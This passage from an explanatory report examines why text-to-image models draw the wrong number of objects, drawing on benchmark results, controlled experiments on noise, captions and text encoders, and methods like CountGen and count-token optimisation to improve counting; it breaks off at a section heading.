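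Another 243 prompts used ordinary language and asked for fewer than ten objects each. No system scored above 0.67 on them, so artificial prompts and large numbers don't fully explain the weak results.

### The newest systems

By late 2026 the leading products included OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5, the model behind ChatGPT Images 2.5, and Google's Nano Banana Pro, also called Gemini 3 Pro Image. In *GenOlympiad*, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) tested both, along with their predecessors and several open models, on 801 prompts that they expected to be very hard. One of the nine prompt categories, "quantity and precision", covers large numbers of objects, but also exact ratios, angles and readings on instruments such as rulers.

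For counting questions, the vision model Gemini 2.5 Flash draws a box around each object and checks whether the boxes fit, and a script then counts them. Across all kinds of question, the automatic verdicts matched the majority of three human raters on 95.3% of 365 questions. The strict score is the percentage of prompts for which the picture meets every requirement, while the relaxed score gives partial credit. For quantity and precision, the scores were:

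| System | Strict score | Relaxed score |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 17.1 | 27.0 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 13.2 | 25.0 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 10.4 | 20.7 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 6.8 | 18.3 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 5.2 | 17.3 |
| Qwen-Image | 3.1 | 7.1 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 2.7 | 11.4 |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | 1.4 | 7.5 |
| Nano Banana | 1.3 | 6.0 |

OpenAI and Google have both improved considerably since their 2025 models, GPT-Image-1 and Nano Banana. The ranking of the top models is less certain. If the nine categories are roughly equal in size, each has about 90 prompts, and Nano Banana Pro's lead over GPT-Image-2.5 is three or four prompts. The weakest models' scores may also be too high, because when Gemini could not place the boxes properly, Hu and colleagues dropped the prompt for that model instead of marking it wrong. This generally happened more often with weaker models.

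GPT-6 Astra, a language model, did much better than any of the image generators by writing code for a web page that draws the scene. Its strict score was 40.8. A program can simply repeat a drawing step 35 times. However, an automatic judge rated GPT-6 Astra's pictures less attractive across the whole benchmark, giving them 4.61 out of 10, compared with 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5.

Hu and colleagues chose prompts that defeat current models, so their scores do not show how often ordinary requests fail. The reported failure rate is lower on *MathGen* (2026), a set of 420 problems that require mathematically correct drawings, including counting tasks with many objects. Hu and colleagues cite an overall pass rate of 53.7% for Nano Banana Pro. Neither figure shows at what number Nano Banana Pro or GPT-Image-2.5 starts to miscount in a simple scene. Measuring that would take a test like T2ICountBench,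 with one kind of object and a result for each number.

In recent tests of open models, Li and colleagues asked for two, three or four whole objects, and people judged 94.4% of the pictures from Qwen-Image-2512 correct. The figure for FLUX.2-dev was 70.9%, largely because it did badly on traffic lights. For chairs, the two models together were correct 99.7% of the time. In 2024, DALL·E 3 had drawn four objects correctly at most half the time. The prompts were different, but that probably doesn't explain such a wide gap. Open models still fail at larger numbers. Yue and Vance asked for 12 to 30 objects, and human counts showed that the models rarely drew the exact number.

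### Counting the parts of an object

A generator can also draw the wrong number of parts on a single object, such as fingers on a hand. Four of the seven things models had to draw in the audit by Li and colleagues were parts. The prompts asked for three or four clover leaflets or turbine blades, and for four to six drawer fronts or power-strip sockets. Human labelers passed 89.8% of these pictures from Qwen-Image-2512 and 62.7% of those from FLUX.2-dev. Nearly all of these FLUX.2-dev pictures were clear enough to count, so most of its failures were wrong counts.

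Across both models, parts passed 76.3% of the time and whole objects 82.7%. The gap is wider without the traffic lights, because phones and chairs alone passed about 97% of the time. Part of the difference may come from the numbers requested, which went up to six for parts but only four for whole objects. Parts also pose another difficulty, because the kind of object often fixes their number. Most clovers have three leaflets and most wind turbines have three blades, so half of the prompts for these two asked for an unusual number, and clover passed 79.6% of the time.

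Li and colleagues did not test fingers or legs. Sockets and drawer fronts usually stay in plain view, while fingers bend and hide behind one another, so a model that draws the right number of sockets on a power strip may still draw a hand with six fingers. Crowding can also produce extra body parts. When Guo and colleagues asked GLM-4 for 15 cats, one had two tails.

Image generators do even worse with fractions and broken objects. GeckoNum includes prompts such as "A pizza cut into 3 slices" and others in which one of several pencils has broken in two. All twelve models scored between 41% and 51% on these prompts. That is close to the 50% a picture can get just for containing the right object, because one of the raters' two questions was often only whether the object was there.

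## Why does the number in the prompt not control the number in the picture?

Researchers have offered four main explanations for wrong counts. Captions in the training data seldom state an exact number. Text encoders may represent numbers poorly. The starting noise may determine the layout before the number can affect it. In a crowded picture, neighbouring objects may merge.

The strongest evidence comes from experiments that change one thing and keep everything else the same. These experiments clearly support a role for the starting noise and partly support one for the training data. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the model tested in the most detail, they suggest that the text encoders are not the main problem. Crowding fits the pattern of scores across prompts, but a direct test in that model did not support it.

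### Captions that seldom state a count

*When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often captions in LAION-2B, a very large set of captioned web images, state a count. The study sampled 5% of the captions with number words and used a language model to pick out phrases such as "two dogs" and skip prices, dates and measurements. It then gave Stable Diffusion 3 Medium 830 prompts for each number. Stable Diffusion did better with numbers that are more common in captions. This correlation doesn't establish the cause, because the common numbers are mostly small, and small numbers may be easier for other reasons.

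To test the cause directly, researchers trained small diffusion models from scratch on rendered pictures of one to ten spheres. The models received the number as a simple code instead of through a text encoder. One training set had equally many pictures of each count. The other imitated the imbalance in web captions, with 22,550 of its 100,000 pictures showing one sphere and only 3,000 showing ten.

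The amount of data mattered more than the mix. With 2,000 pictures, the models memorised them and scored almost perfectly. With 10,000 or 50,000, they could no longer memorise them all and had not yet learned to count, so accuracy dropped sharply, especially with the uneven mix. With 100,000, accuracy recovered for both mixes. Accuracy stayed above 90% throughout on two other tasks, giving a sphere and a cube the right colours and placing one sphere at a set angle from another.

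In the runs that failed, counting accuracy rose early and then fell, first for the largest numbers, while the training loss kept improving. The loss measures how well the model predicts noise over the whole picture, so a model can lower it without getting the number of objects right.

Captions also leave out most combinations of number and object. Jeong and colleagues simulated this by withholding some pairs of colour and number from training, while still including every colour and every number. Accuracy on the withheld pairs fell as they withheld more, and the typical error was one sphere too many or too few. A prompt for nineteen cribs probably uses a combination that hardly any caption contains.

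A shortage of exact counts in the training data is probably not the whole problem, because fine-tuning on exact counts did not fix it. In *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) pasted line drawings onto grey backgrounds and produced up to 500,000 pictures, each with an exact count of 1 to 50 objects. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev on these pictures. Exact-match accuracy stayed below 23% in every run, even on the training set.

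The training did reduce the models' errors. FLUX.1-dev's average error fell from 13.8 objects to between 4 and 5, but increasing the training set from 1,000 to 500,000 pictures did not steadily reduce it further. A version trained on 5,000 pictures, none of which showed rabbits, drew the right number of rabbits in 78% of cases when asked for up to ten and in 3% when asked for between 20 and 30.

Jeong and colleagues had a worse result when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on about 1,500 more realistic pictures. The model became more accurate on spatial relations but worse at counting.

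Both groups used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original network unchanged. Their results therefore don't show what a large model would learn if its captions had stated exact counts from the start. The sphere models' recovery at 100,000 pictures suggests that such a model could learn to count to at least ten.

### Five models, one change at a time

Zhao and colleagues attributed the failure mainly to the starting noise. Using a version of FLUX.1-dev trained on 5,000 pictures, they generated 300,000 pictures by combining each of 100 starting noises with 3,000 prompts. Each noise tended to produce a particular number of objects, in nearly the same positions, regardless of the prompt. When they wrote a suitable layout into the noise, exact-match accuracy rose from 20.0% to 85.3%.

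That model had been trained on synthetic pictures, so its behaviour might not be typical. The same-noise study by Yue and Vance, published in November 2026, tested five open models as released. The prompts had the form "a photo of twelve cribs", with 64 everyday objects and counts from 2 to 30. For a given object and seed, the images for every count were generated from the same starting noise.

People counted the objects in 3,088 of the pictures without seeing the prompt or the model's name. Two people counted the objects in each picture, and a third did so if they disagreed. The first two agreed on 50% to 82% of pictures, depending on the batch, because generated crowds are often hard to count. The final counts were more consistent. Automatic detectors counted the objects in all the pictures, but they miss many in dense crowds, so the comparisons between models rely on people's counts of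 16 kinds of object.

Yue and Vance's main measure is the order statistic. Let $n_{js}(c)$ be the number of objects in the picture for object type $j$, seed $s$ and request $c$. For two requests $c < c'$,

$$\text{order} = \Pr\left[\,n_{js}(c') > n_{js}(c)\;\middle|\;n_{js}(c') \neq n_{js}(c)\,\right]$$

This is the share of same-noise pairs, excluding ties, in which the prompt asking for more objects produces more objects. A model that always counts correctly scores 1, and a model whose counts are unrelated to the request scores 0.5.

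For comparison, Yue and Vance simulated a "loose estimator". When asked for $c$ objects, it draws $\text{round}(c\,e^{bz})$, where $z$ is a standard normal random number and $b$ is between 0.30 and 0.45. With $b = 0.45$ and a request for 25, about two thirds of the pictures would have between 16 and 39 objects, and fewer than 4% would have exactly 25. Even so, the request for 25 would give more objects than a request for 12 in about 88% of pairs. Yue and Vance count a number as within a model's reach if the model orders its pictures at least as well as this estimator.

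The table gives the order by people's counts. The requests in the second column were 12, 16, 20 and 25.

| Model | Order, 2 to 8 | Order, 12 to 25 | Order, pairs with 30 | Exact, 12 to 30 | Where it stops following the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0% | soon after 10 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 4% | soon after 10 |
| SDXL | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 3% | depends on the objects |
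| FLUX.2 [klein] | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 13% | somewhere past 25 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 21% | somewhere past 25 |
| Loose estimator | 0.85 to 0.92 | 0.72 to 0.80 | | 5% to 7% | |

All five models respond to small numbers, but they differ beyond ten. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's median stayed between 4.5 and 8.5 objects for every request from 12 to 30. FLUX.1-dev's median was 4 objects for a request of 12 and 1.5 for a request of 30. FLUX.2 [klein] went from 12 objects to 20 as the request rose from 12 to 25, then fell to 9 at 30.

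SDXL did better with another set of objects, chosen because a detector could find them easily. On that set, its order was 0.78 between 12 and 25, and the groups it drew kept getting larger up to 30.

Several models had trouble with requests for 30 objects. In five of the seven tests that included both 25 and 30, the median count was lower for 30. The word "thirty" itself may be part of the cause, but 16 kinds of object are too few to tell. The small sample also makes the other estimates uncertain. For example, the 95% interval for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for requests between 12 and 25 is 0.43 to 0.69. In direct comparisons on the same objects, Qwen-Image and FLUX.2 [klein] both ordered these requests better than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev did, but most other rankings are still uncertain.

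### What exact-match scores miss

For requests between 12 and 30, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium drew exactly the requested number in 4% of pictures, and the loose estimator matches it in 5% to 7%. An exact-match benchmark would score them about the same, although the estimator responds to the request and the model does not. Their order scores show the difference, with 0.57 for the model and 0.72 to 0.80 for the estimator.

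Partial credit doesn't solve the problem. A model that always draws sixteen objects misses requests for 12, 16, 20, 25 and 30 by an average of 27% of the request. The loose estimator misses by 25% with $b = 0.30$ and by 38% with $b = 0.45$, so the constant guess can beat a model that responds to the number. The score that Wadhwa and colleagues use in NumBench subtracts this kind of error from 1, so with perfect detectors it would give the constant guess 0.73 on these requests.

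Object detectors can also miscount. When the prompt asked FLUX.2 [klein] for 25 objects instead of 12, people counted more objects in the pictures, but Grounding DINO, a widely used detector, counted fewer.

Yue and Vance recommend a small extra test. Researchers would choose a few dozen kinds of object and request four or five widely spaced numbers of each, all above ten, using one starting noise per kind. People would count the objects in the pictures, and the researchers would report the order of the counts. The test requires control of the starting noise, which limits its use on commercial products, and Yue and Vance did not test any of those products.

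### The starting noise sets the layout, but not the size of the crowd

In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, changing the number in the prompt for a large crowd of objects changes the count, but in no consistent direction, so the starting noise alone does not fix the count. Yue and Vance measured the size of the change as the average absolute difference in $\log(1+n)$ between two pictures, where $n$ is the number of objects. A difference of 0.51 is like going from 8 objects to 14. The thumbnail correlations in the table show how much of the layout survived for requests of 12, 20 and 30.

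| What changed | Thumbnail correlation | Change in count, requests 2, 4, 8 | Change in count, requests 12, 20, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| The seed | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Spelling, such as "12" for "twelve" | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| "photograph" for "photo" | not reported | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Only the fine-scale noise | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

When a prompt asks for a few objects, changing the number changes the count in the picture much more than anything else does, and nearly always in the right direction. When it asks for many, changing the number affects the count about as much as changing the seed or spelling the same number differently. Across nine requests from 12 to 30 and two seeds, the larger request gave more objects in exactly half of the pairs whose counts differed.

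The last row of the table comes from an experiment that separates the coarse part of the noise from the fine part. Any array of noise is a sum of waves, some of which cross the picture only once or twice while others repeat many times. A Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}$ splits the array into these waves. Yue and Vance took two starting noises with transforms $F_1$ and $F_2$ and combined them:

$$z_f = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\bigl[\mathbf{1}[r \le f]\,F_1 + \mathbf{1}[r > f]\,F_2\bigr]$$

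Here $r$ is the number of cycles per picture width. Waves with up to $f$ cycles come from the first noise, and finer waves come from the second. The result is still ordinary random noise, so the model can start from it. With $f = 8$, the second noise supplies 98% of the variance, because only about 200 of the 9,216 waves in this model's 96 × 96 latent have 8 or fewer cycles.

This replacement preserved the layout about as well as a new number did. For large requests, though, it changed the count about two-thirds as much as a new number did (a ratio of 0.69 in people's counts of 16 kinds of object, with a wide 95% interval from 0.38 to 1.20). That change was still two and a half times as large as the difference between two separate counts of the same picture.

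The coarse noise therefore determines the layout of a large crowd, but the number of objects also depends on finer details unrelated to the prompt. Zhao and colleagues also found that the noise determined the layout, and that it determined the count too, but only after training on synthetic pictures.

Yue and Vance also measured when the layout and the count settle during generation. After about ten of the 40 steps, the coarse layout was nearly final in every run. The count had settled in 47% of runs with prompts for 4 objects and in only 28% of those with prompts for 25. They ran their detector on blurry intermediate pictures, so the count may settle somewhat earlier than they measured.

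In both Qwen-Image and FLUX.2 [klein], replacing the fine noise changed the count roughly half as much as changing the requested number did for smaller requests, and about four-fifths as much for requests between 20 and 30, near the limit of the models' range. Fine noise affects the count at every size, but the effect of the requested number weakens as the request grows.

### Is the number lost in the text encoder?

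The text encoder is probably not the main cause of wrong counts, because its vectors for numbers such as "twelve" and "twenty-five" differ enough to be put mostly in the right order. Yue and Vance trained a simple linear model to predict the number from the encoder's output in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They left out one number word at a time and checked whether the prediction put it in the right order relative to the others. For numbers from 12 to 30, the order was right in 89% of pairs using the summary vector from CLIP, compared with 98% for small numbers. Every other text input to the image network gave between 85% and 97%.

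The encoders therefore pass on the size of the number, but the image network makes little use of it. Yue and Vance gave the network the same partly denoised picture with different prompts and compared its predictions during the first ten denoising steps. Changing "two" to "four" altered the prediction 2.8 times as much as changing "two" to "2", but changing "twelve" to "twenty-five" altered it only 1.3 times as much as changing "twelve" to "12". For "twenty" and "thirty" the ratio was 0.8, so changing the spelling altered the prediction more than changing the number.

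Timing does not explain this. Switching the number for only five steps affected the count for small numbers in the first ten steps and hardly at all afterwards. Switching "twelve" and "twenty-five" in the first five steps changed the count for 64% of object types, but only 46% of those changes were in the right direction. Writing the number in digits changed the count for 59% of object types.

Exaggerating the difference between the two prompts to strengthen the effect did not make the object count rise with the number requested when that number was large. Adding the difference between "four" and "two" to a request for twelve lowered the median count from 8 objects to 4 rather than raising it. Giving CLIP and T5 different numbers showed that either encoder can steer small counts but not large ones.

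Further training helped only a little. Yue and Vance fine-tuned the model on 2,037 of its own pictures with verified counts, most of which showed 12 to 30 objects. Afterwards the model drew a median of 12 objects, the most common crowd size in the training pictures, whether the prompt asked for 12, 16, 20 or 25.

A diffusion model can also be used as a crude counter. Researchers add noise to an existing picture and check which prompt lets the model predict that noise best. When Zhao and colleagues tested FLUX.1-dev this way on pictures of rabbits, its estimates clustered around 14 for smaller groups and 30 for larger ones. In Yue and Vance's version, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium could separate pictures of two objects from pictures of four almost perfectly, but was much less reliable with 12 and 25. This suggests that the weak point is the image network's learned connection between number words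 and large groups.

Better encoders may still help. FLUX.2 [klein] and Qwen-Image, the two models with the longest reach, both use language models as encoders. They also differ from the other three in size and training, so the comparison is consistent with a benefit from the encoder but doesn't prove one. In the sphere experiment by Jeong and colleagues, counting failed at intermediate data sizes without a text encoder, so a poor encoder can't be the only cause of wrong counts.

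### Showing the count instead of naming it

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium can draw large numbers of objects accurately if it starts from a layout that already contains the right number. Yue and Vance cut an object out of one of the model's own pictures and pasted the requested number of copies into a grid. They converted the grid to a latent, mixed 9% of it with 91% noise, and let the model complete the last 31 of its 40 steps with the ordinary prompt.

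People counted exactly the requested number of objects in 59% of these pictures, compared with 4% when the model had only the prompt. Both figures come from 80 pictures, with requests for 12, 16, 20, 25 and 30 of each of 16 kinds of object.

In a larger test, where a detector counted the objects, a grid of plain ellipses in the object's average colour gave an exact count 24% of the time, a grid of copies of a different object 35%, and a grid of copies of the object itself 52%. No wording did better than 7%, including a sentence such as "twelve cribs arranged in three rows of four". Models designed to accept a box for each object also did well with the same grid. People found exact counts in 46% of pictures from GLIGEN and 68% from InstanceAssemble.

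When the number in the prompt differed from the number in the grid, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, SDXL and FLUX.1-dev drew the prompt's number in at most 3.5% of pictures. They kept the grid's number in 50% to 64%, after a correction for chance. But when the prompt named a different object, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium repainted most of the grid as that object in 75% of pictures.

The grid had an advantage over the prompt in setting the count, because the model started from the grid after the early steps in which number words have their effect. When the model started earlier, words for small numbers moved the count towards the number requested, but words for large numbers still had very little effect. The method also lowered the pictures' scores on an automatic measure of how much people like them, so Yue and Vance treat it as a probe and do not recommend it for generating crowds.

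### Crowding

Objects might also disappear because there isn't enough space to keep them apart. Wadhwa and colleagues built a simple model of these spatial collisions. Suppose a picture has $M$ places, each big enough for one separate object, and the generator puts each of $n$ objects into a place at random. Two objects in the same place merge into one.

The first object always has a place to itself. The second avoids it with probability $1 - 1/M$, the third avoids both with probability $1 - 2/M$, and so on. The probability that all $n$ objects stay separate is the product:

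$$P(\text{all separate}) = \left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)\left(1-\frac{2}{M}\right)\cdots\left(1-\frac{n-1}{M}\right) \le \exp\left(-\frac{n(n-1)}{2M}\right)$$

The expected number of visible objects follows from the chance that a given place stays empty, which is $(1-1/M)^n$. If $R$ is the number of occupied places, then

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = M\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)^n\right], \qquad \mathbb{E}[n-R] \approx \frac{n(n-1)}{2M}$$

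The approximation for the expected loss holds when $n$ is small compared with $M$. It is based on the number of pairs of objects that could collide, so the loss grows roughly with the square of the number of objects requested.

With 100 places, ten objects all stay separate with probability 0.63, and the average loss is 0.44 of an object. With thirty objects, the probability is below 1% and the average loss is about four objects, so tripling the request makes the loss about nine times as large. With 100 objects, only 63 are expected to be visible.

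A generator that coordinates its placement would do better. Suppose that each object goes to an empty place with probability $\lambda$ and to a random place otherwise, and let $q = 1-\lambda$. If $R$ places are already full, the next object fills a new one with probability $1 - qR/M$. Applying this rule $n$ times gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \frac{M - M\,(1-q/M)^n}{q}$$

and the loss is about $q$ times the earlier one. With $\lambda = 0.5$, thirty objects in 100 places lose about two on average instead of four.

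The model predicts better counts when a prompt asks for a regular arrangement. NumBench results fit this prediction, with average scores across nine systems of 0.45 for prompts that ask for a grid, 0.31 for a scene and 0.32 for a random arrangement. However, asking for a grid may also produce larger objects or plainer backgrounds, which make objects easier for detectors to find. Wadhwa and colleagues accept that their comparison cannot separate these effects and do not treat it as proof that collisions cause the errors. They also did not report a matching average for prompts that specify no arrangement.

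The collision model can only remove objects, so it cannot explain why models draw too many. This is a serious gap, because all twelve models tested by Kajić and colleagues tended to draw too many objects for requests up to ten. The collision model also cannot explain objects of the wrong kind, or a learned preference for the group sizes common in photographs. With a fixed number of places, a larger request always raises its expected count, so it cannot explain why FLUX.1-dev drew a median of 8 objects when asked for 16 but only 1.5 when asked for 30.

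Yue and Vance tested the role of space by adding "seen from far away" to the prompts for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. This halved the area of each object, and the objects covered about a third of a typical picture instead of more than half. The order for requests from 12 to 30 was 0.54 with the phrase and 0.46 without it, a difference within the margin of error. Adding the word "tiny" raised the order to 0.65 when measured with one detector, but there was no clear improvement when measured with another.

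The same model can also draw far more objects in a picture than it usually does. After Yue and Vance trained a version on crowds with shuffled number words, its median count was between 33 and 36 objects for every requested number from 12 to 25.

When Jeong and colleagues restricted each sphere to a set region of the picture, counting accuracy rose sharply at every size of training set. But three spheres always occupied the same three regions, so a model could learn which regions go with each number without learning to count. The spheres in the original training pictures never overlapped, so merging there was not the problem.

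Collisions could still account for some of the missing objects when a prompt asks for 50 or 100. Yue and Vance's main tests stopped at 30, and above 50 even people disagree about how many objects a picture contains.

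## Which methods make the count more accurate?

The methods that improve counting accuracy most give the image network a location for each object instead of relying on the number word. Rewording the prompt seldom helps, and training on counts has so far helped mainly with small numbers. Most published work uses open models such as SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, and prompts that name one kind of object.

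### Rewording the prompt

Someone drawing 15 apples might draw a row of five three times. In a second experiment with T2ICountBench, Guo and colleagues tried to get models to do something similar by rewording the prompts. One template turned a request for twelve watermelons into "3 times 4 watermelons". The others split the number into a sum, asked for a grid, or said where the objects should go. All 15 models drew one to fifteen objects in plain home scenes, and a prompt again passed if one of four pictures was right.

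The original wording passed 42% of the time. The rate fell to 34% with the grid wording, 26% with the product, 23% with the sum and 20% with the positions. Only three of the 60 combinations of model and rewording beat the original, by at most two percentage points.

Part of the loss probably comes from the product template's odd phrasing. A prime number can't be split into smaller factors, so the template turned "7 apples" into "1 times 7 apples". Requests for two, three and five objects, which are among the easiest, made up a fifth of the prompts. Firefly 3's accuracy fell from 42% to 10% with this template, so it must have failed on at least half of these easy requests, even though the template only added "1 times" to them.

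Guo and colleagues suggest that CLIP text encoders cannot interpret such instructions, and that developers have not trained models with better encoders to follow instructions strictly enough. They tested neither idea. Another likely reason is that the new prompt contains the numbers three and four but not twelve, and a plain diffusion model has no step that multiplies them.

Listing the objects one by one helped slightly in a test by Zhao and colleagues. Their version of FLUX.1-dev, fine-tuned on line drawings, drew the exact number in 25.8% of cases with the list and 20.0% without it. Yue and Vance asked Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for large numbers of objects and tried the model's native resolution, other guidance scales and picking the best of four pictures. None of these gave an exact count more than 6.2% of the time.

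### Steering attention

*Make It Count* (Binyamin, Tewel and colleagues, 2024) introduced CountGen, a method that works with SDXL. It finds the objects in a half-finished picture, corrects their number and generates the picture again.

CountGen first runs SDXL to the halfway noise level, 500 out of 1,000. Cross-attention shows which locations belong to cats, but it doesn't separate one cat from another, because both draw on the word "cats". Binyamin and colleagues therefore searched the self-attention layers, where locations exchange information, and found one whose features differ clearly between cats. A clustering algorithm groups the cat locations by these features. Each group becomes a mask, the outline of one object, so CountGen can count the objects before the picture is finished.

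If there are too many masks, the program deletes the smallest. If there are too few, a second network adds one at a time and shifts the others slightly to make room. This network was trained on about 10,000 pairs of layouts that SDXL produced. The two layouts in each pair came from the same starting noise but from prompts that differed by one object, such as "two cats" and "three cats". The method depends on most of the layout staying in place when the number in the prompt changes, an effect that Yue and Vance later measured.

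SDXL then generates the picture again under two constraints. The first is a loss that compares the noun's cross-attention with the corrected masks:

$$L(c,m) = -\sum_i w_i\,\bigl(m_i \log c_i + (1-m_i)\log(1-c_i)\bigr)$$

Here $c_i$ is the attention score at location $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 inside the masks and 0 outside. The weight $w_i$ is 10 inside the masks and 1 outside, so a missing cat raises the loss more than a stray one. The program lowers this loss during the first half of the noise levels. The second constraint, applied only at the start, stops background locations from receiving information from object locations. This keeps extra cats from forming behind the planned ones.

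Binyamin and colleagues tested CountGen on 200 prompts for two to ten objects, and people counted the objects in the pictures. CountGen drew the exact number in 54% of pictures, compared with 26% for SDXL alone and 38% for DALL·E 3, though DALL·E 3 was slightly more accurate than CountGen for two and three objects. Repeating the noun in the prompt, as in "a cat and a cat and a cat", lowered SDXL's accuracy to 18%.

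Bounded Attention also directs attention to set regions, but a user, or a language model that plans the layout, must supply a box for each object. With randomly placed boxes it scored 30%. Replacing only the boxes with CountGen's natural layouts, or only the enforcement method with CountGen's, raised the score to 42–44%, so both the layout and the way of enforcing it contribute.

Wadhwa and colleagues ran both methods on all the prompts in NumBench, which gives partial credit for near misses.

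| Requested number | SDXL, one kind | CountGen, one kind | Bounded Attention, one kind | CountGen, two kinds | Bounded Attention, two kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 25 | 0.553 | 0.692 | 0.623 | 0.610 | 0.641 |
| 26 to 50 | 0.360 | 0.485 | 0.442 | 0.410 | 0.435 |
| 51 to 75 | 0.222 | 0.311 | 0.284 | 0.230 | 0.251 |
| 76 to 100 | 0.076 | 0.129 | 0.110 | 0.088 | 0.100 |

CountGen leads with one kind of object and Bounded Attention with two. This fits their designs, since Binyamin and colleagues built and tested CountGen for one kind. Its layout network has only ten output channels, one per object, so its low scores for large numbers are weak evidence of how well attention steering would work with a layout network designed for many objects.

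### Optimising a count token

A program can also search for a better way of encoding the number. In *Iterative Object Count Optimization for Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, Zafar, Wolf and Schwartz (2024) add one vector, the count token, to the encoded prompt. The image model draws a picture, a counting network estimates the number of objects, and the program changes the token in the direction that should reduce the error. It repeats this about 30 times. Calculating how the token affects the picture through dozens of denoising steps would take too much memory, so Zafar and colleagues use SDXL-Turbo, which can draw a picture in one step.

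The counting network has to be differentiable, meaning that a small change in the picture must produce a small change in the estimate. CLIP-Count meets this condition. It produces a map $\Phi$ of where objects are likely to be, and the estimate is the sum of the map times a fixed scale. The right scale depends on the viewpoint, however, so the estimates are often wrong. An object detector such as YOLO is usually more reliable, but its count jumps from one whole number to the next and gives the program no direction. Zafar and colleagues combined the two:

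$$\text{Count}(x) = \hat\lambda \sum_i \Phi_i(x), \qquad \hat\lambda = \frac{n_D(x)}{\sum_i \Phi_i(x)}$$

Here $n_D(x)$ is the detector's count for picture $x$. The estimate always equals this count. If the program treats $\hat\lambda$ as a constant within each round, the map still determines the direction of the update.

They tested both versions on requests for one to 25 objects. The table gives the average error in objects, as measured by each counter.

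| Method | Error by CLIP-Count | Error by YOLO |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo alone | 15.6 | 14.93 |
| Token, fixed scale | 4.13 | 11.36 |
| Token, scale set by YOLO | 9.34 | 7.72 |

Each version does best when measured by the counter that guided it. The fixed-scale version cuts the error by nearly three quarters when measured by CLIP-Count but by only a quarter when measured by YOLO, so much of its apparent gain comes from fitting CLIP-Count's estimates. Even the best YOLO result is modest. A model that always drew 13 objects would miss these requests by an average of 6.2, though YOLO's counting mistakes may inflate the measured error.

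When 50 participants were shown 20 pairs of pictures, they chose the optimised picture over the unmodified model's as the more accurate one 88% of the time. A finished token also works in other prompts, but imprecisely. When Zafar and colleagues reused tokens for ten objects on other kinds of object, the average error was still more than six.

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *YOLO-Count*, replaced the counter with one that is differentiable throughout. Older counters learn to place a small blob at the centre of each object, and they tend to overcount large objects. YOLO-Count spreads a total of 1 evenly over each object's area:

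$$y(p) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{M_i(p)}{N_i}$$

For each of the $K$ objects, $M_i(p)$ is 1 if pixel $p$ belongs to object $i$, and $N_i$ is the number of pixels in that object. A large dog and a small one each add 1 to the sum.

Zeng and colleagues asked SDXL-Turbo for 25, 50, 75 and 100 objects and counted the results by hand. Using YOLO-Count brought the counts closer to the requested numbers than the other counters they tried. CountGD is accurate but not differentiable, so they had to use a substitute loss, which failed to correct the count and made the pictures worse. Counters that use blobs left large errors, perhaps because they were trained on photographs rather than generated pictures.

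YOLO-Count also miscounts, by an average of 14.8 objects on FSC147, a standard test set for counting, but only 1.65 on another set. A token can therefore produce an image with the wrong number of objects even when YOLO-Count's count matches the request, particularly if the objects are densely crowded.

### Shaping the starting noise

Zhao and colleagues, who had found that the starting noise fixes the layout, wrote a layout with the right number of places into the noise. They tried three ways of marking a box for each object. One shrinks the noise inside the box to a tenth of its strength, and another fills every box with the same patch of noise. The third adds a soft bump at the centre of each box:

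$$z(\mathbf{x}) = \epsilon(\mathbf{x}) + \sum_{j=1}^{N} w\,\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert \mathbf{x}-\mu_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma_j^2}\right)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is ordinary noise, $\mu_j$ is the centre of box $j$, $\sigma_j$ grows with the size of the box, and $w$ is 0.3. They repeated their fine-tuning of FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 line drawings, this time with marked noise, so that the model learned to draw an object at each mark. They again tested it on rabbits, with 500 pictures. The table gives exact-match accuracy in per cent.

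| Starting noise | Up to 10 | 10 to 20 | 20 to 30 | Over 30 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.8 | 19.0 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 20.0 |
| Soft bumps | 86.7 | 62.0 | 30.0 | 12.4 | 39.2 |
| Same patch in every box | 95.6 | 97.0 | 87.6 | 63.8 | 81.0 |
| Weaker noise in every box | 87.8 | 94.9 | 96.2 | 75.0 | 85.3 |

These are the largest gains from any of the methods, but the task was easy in other respects. The training drawings had no overlap, perspective or background scenery. The test also doesn't show whether the method works with two kinds of object or in a scene that constrains where things can go, such as birds on a wire. The model also doesn't work out the number from the prompt, because the boxes already specify it.

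Zhao and colleagues tested more natural scenes with only two to six objects. FLUX.1-dev drew the exact number in 72.5% of them as released, 74.8% after fine-tuning with ordinary noise, and 86.3% with soft bumps. For six objects, weaker noise in the boxes worked best, at 72.7% against 60.8% for ordinary noise. Zhao and colleagues did not test natural scenes with more than six objects, where ordinary models fail most. Yue and Vance's noised grid may help with these, since it worked for 12 to 30 everyday objects without fine-tuning.

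### Training on counts

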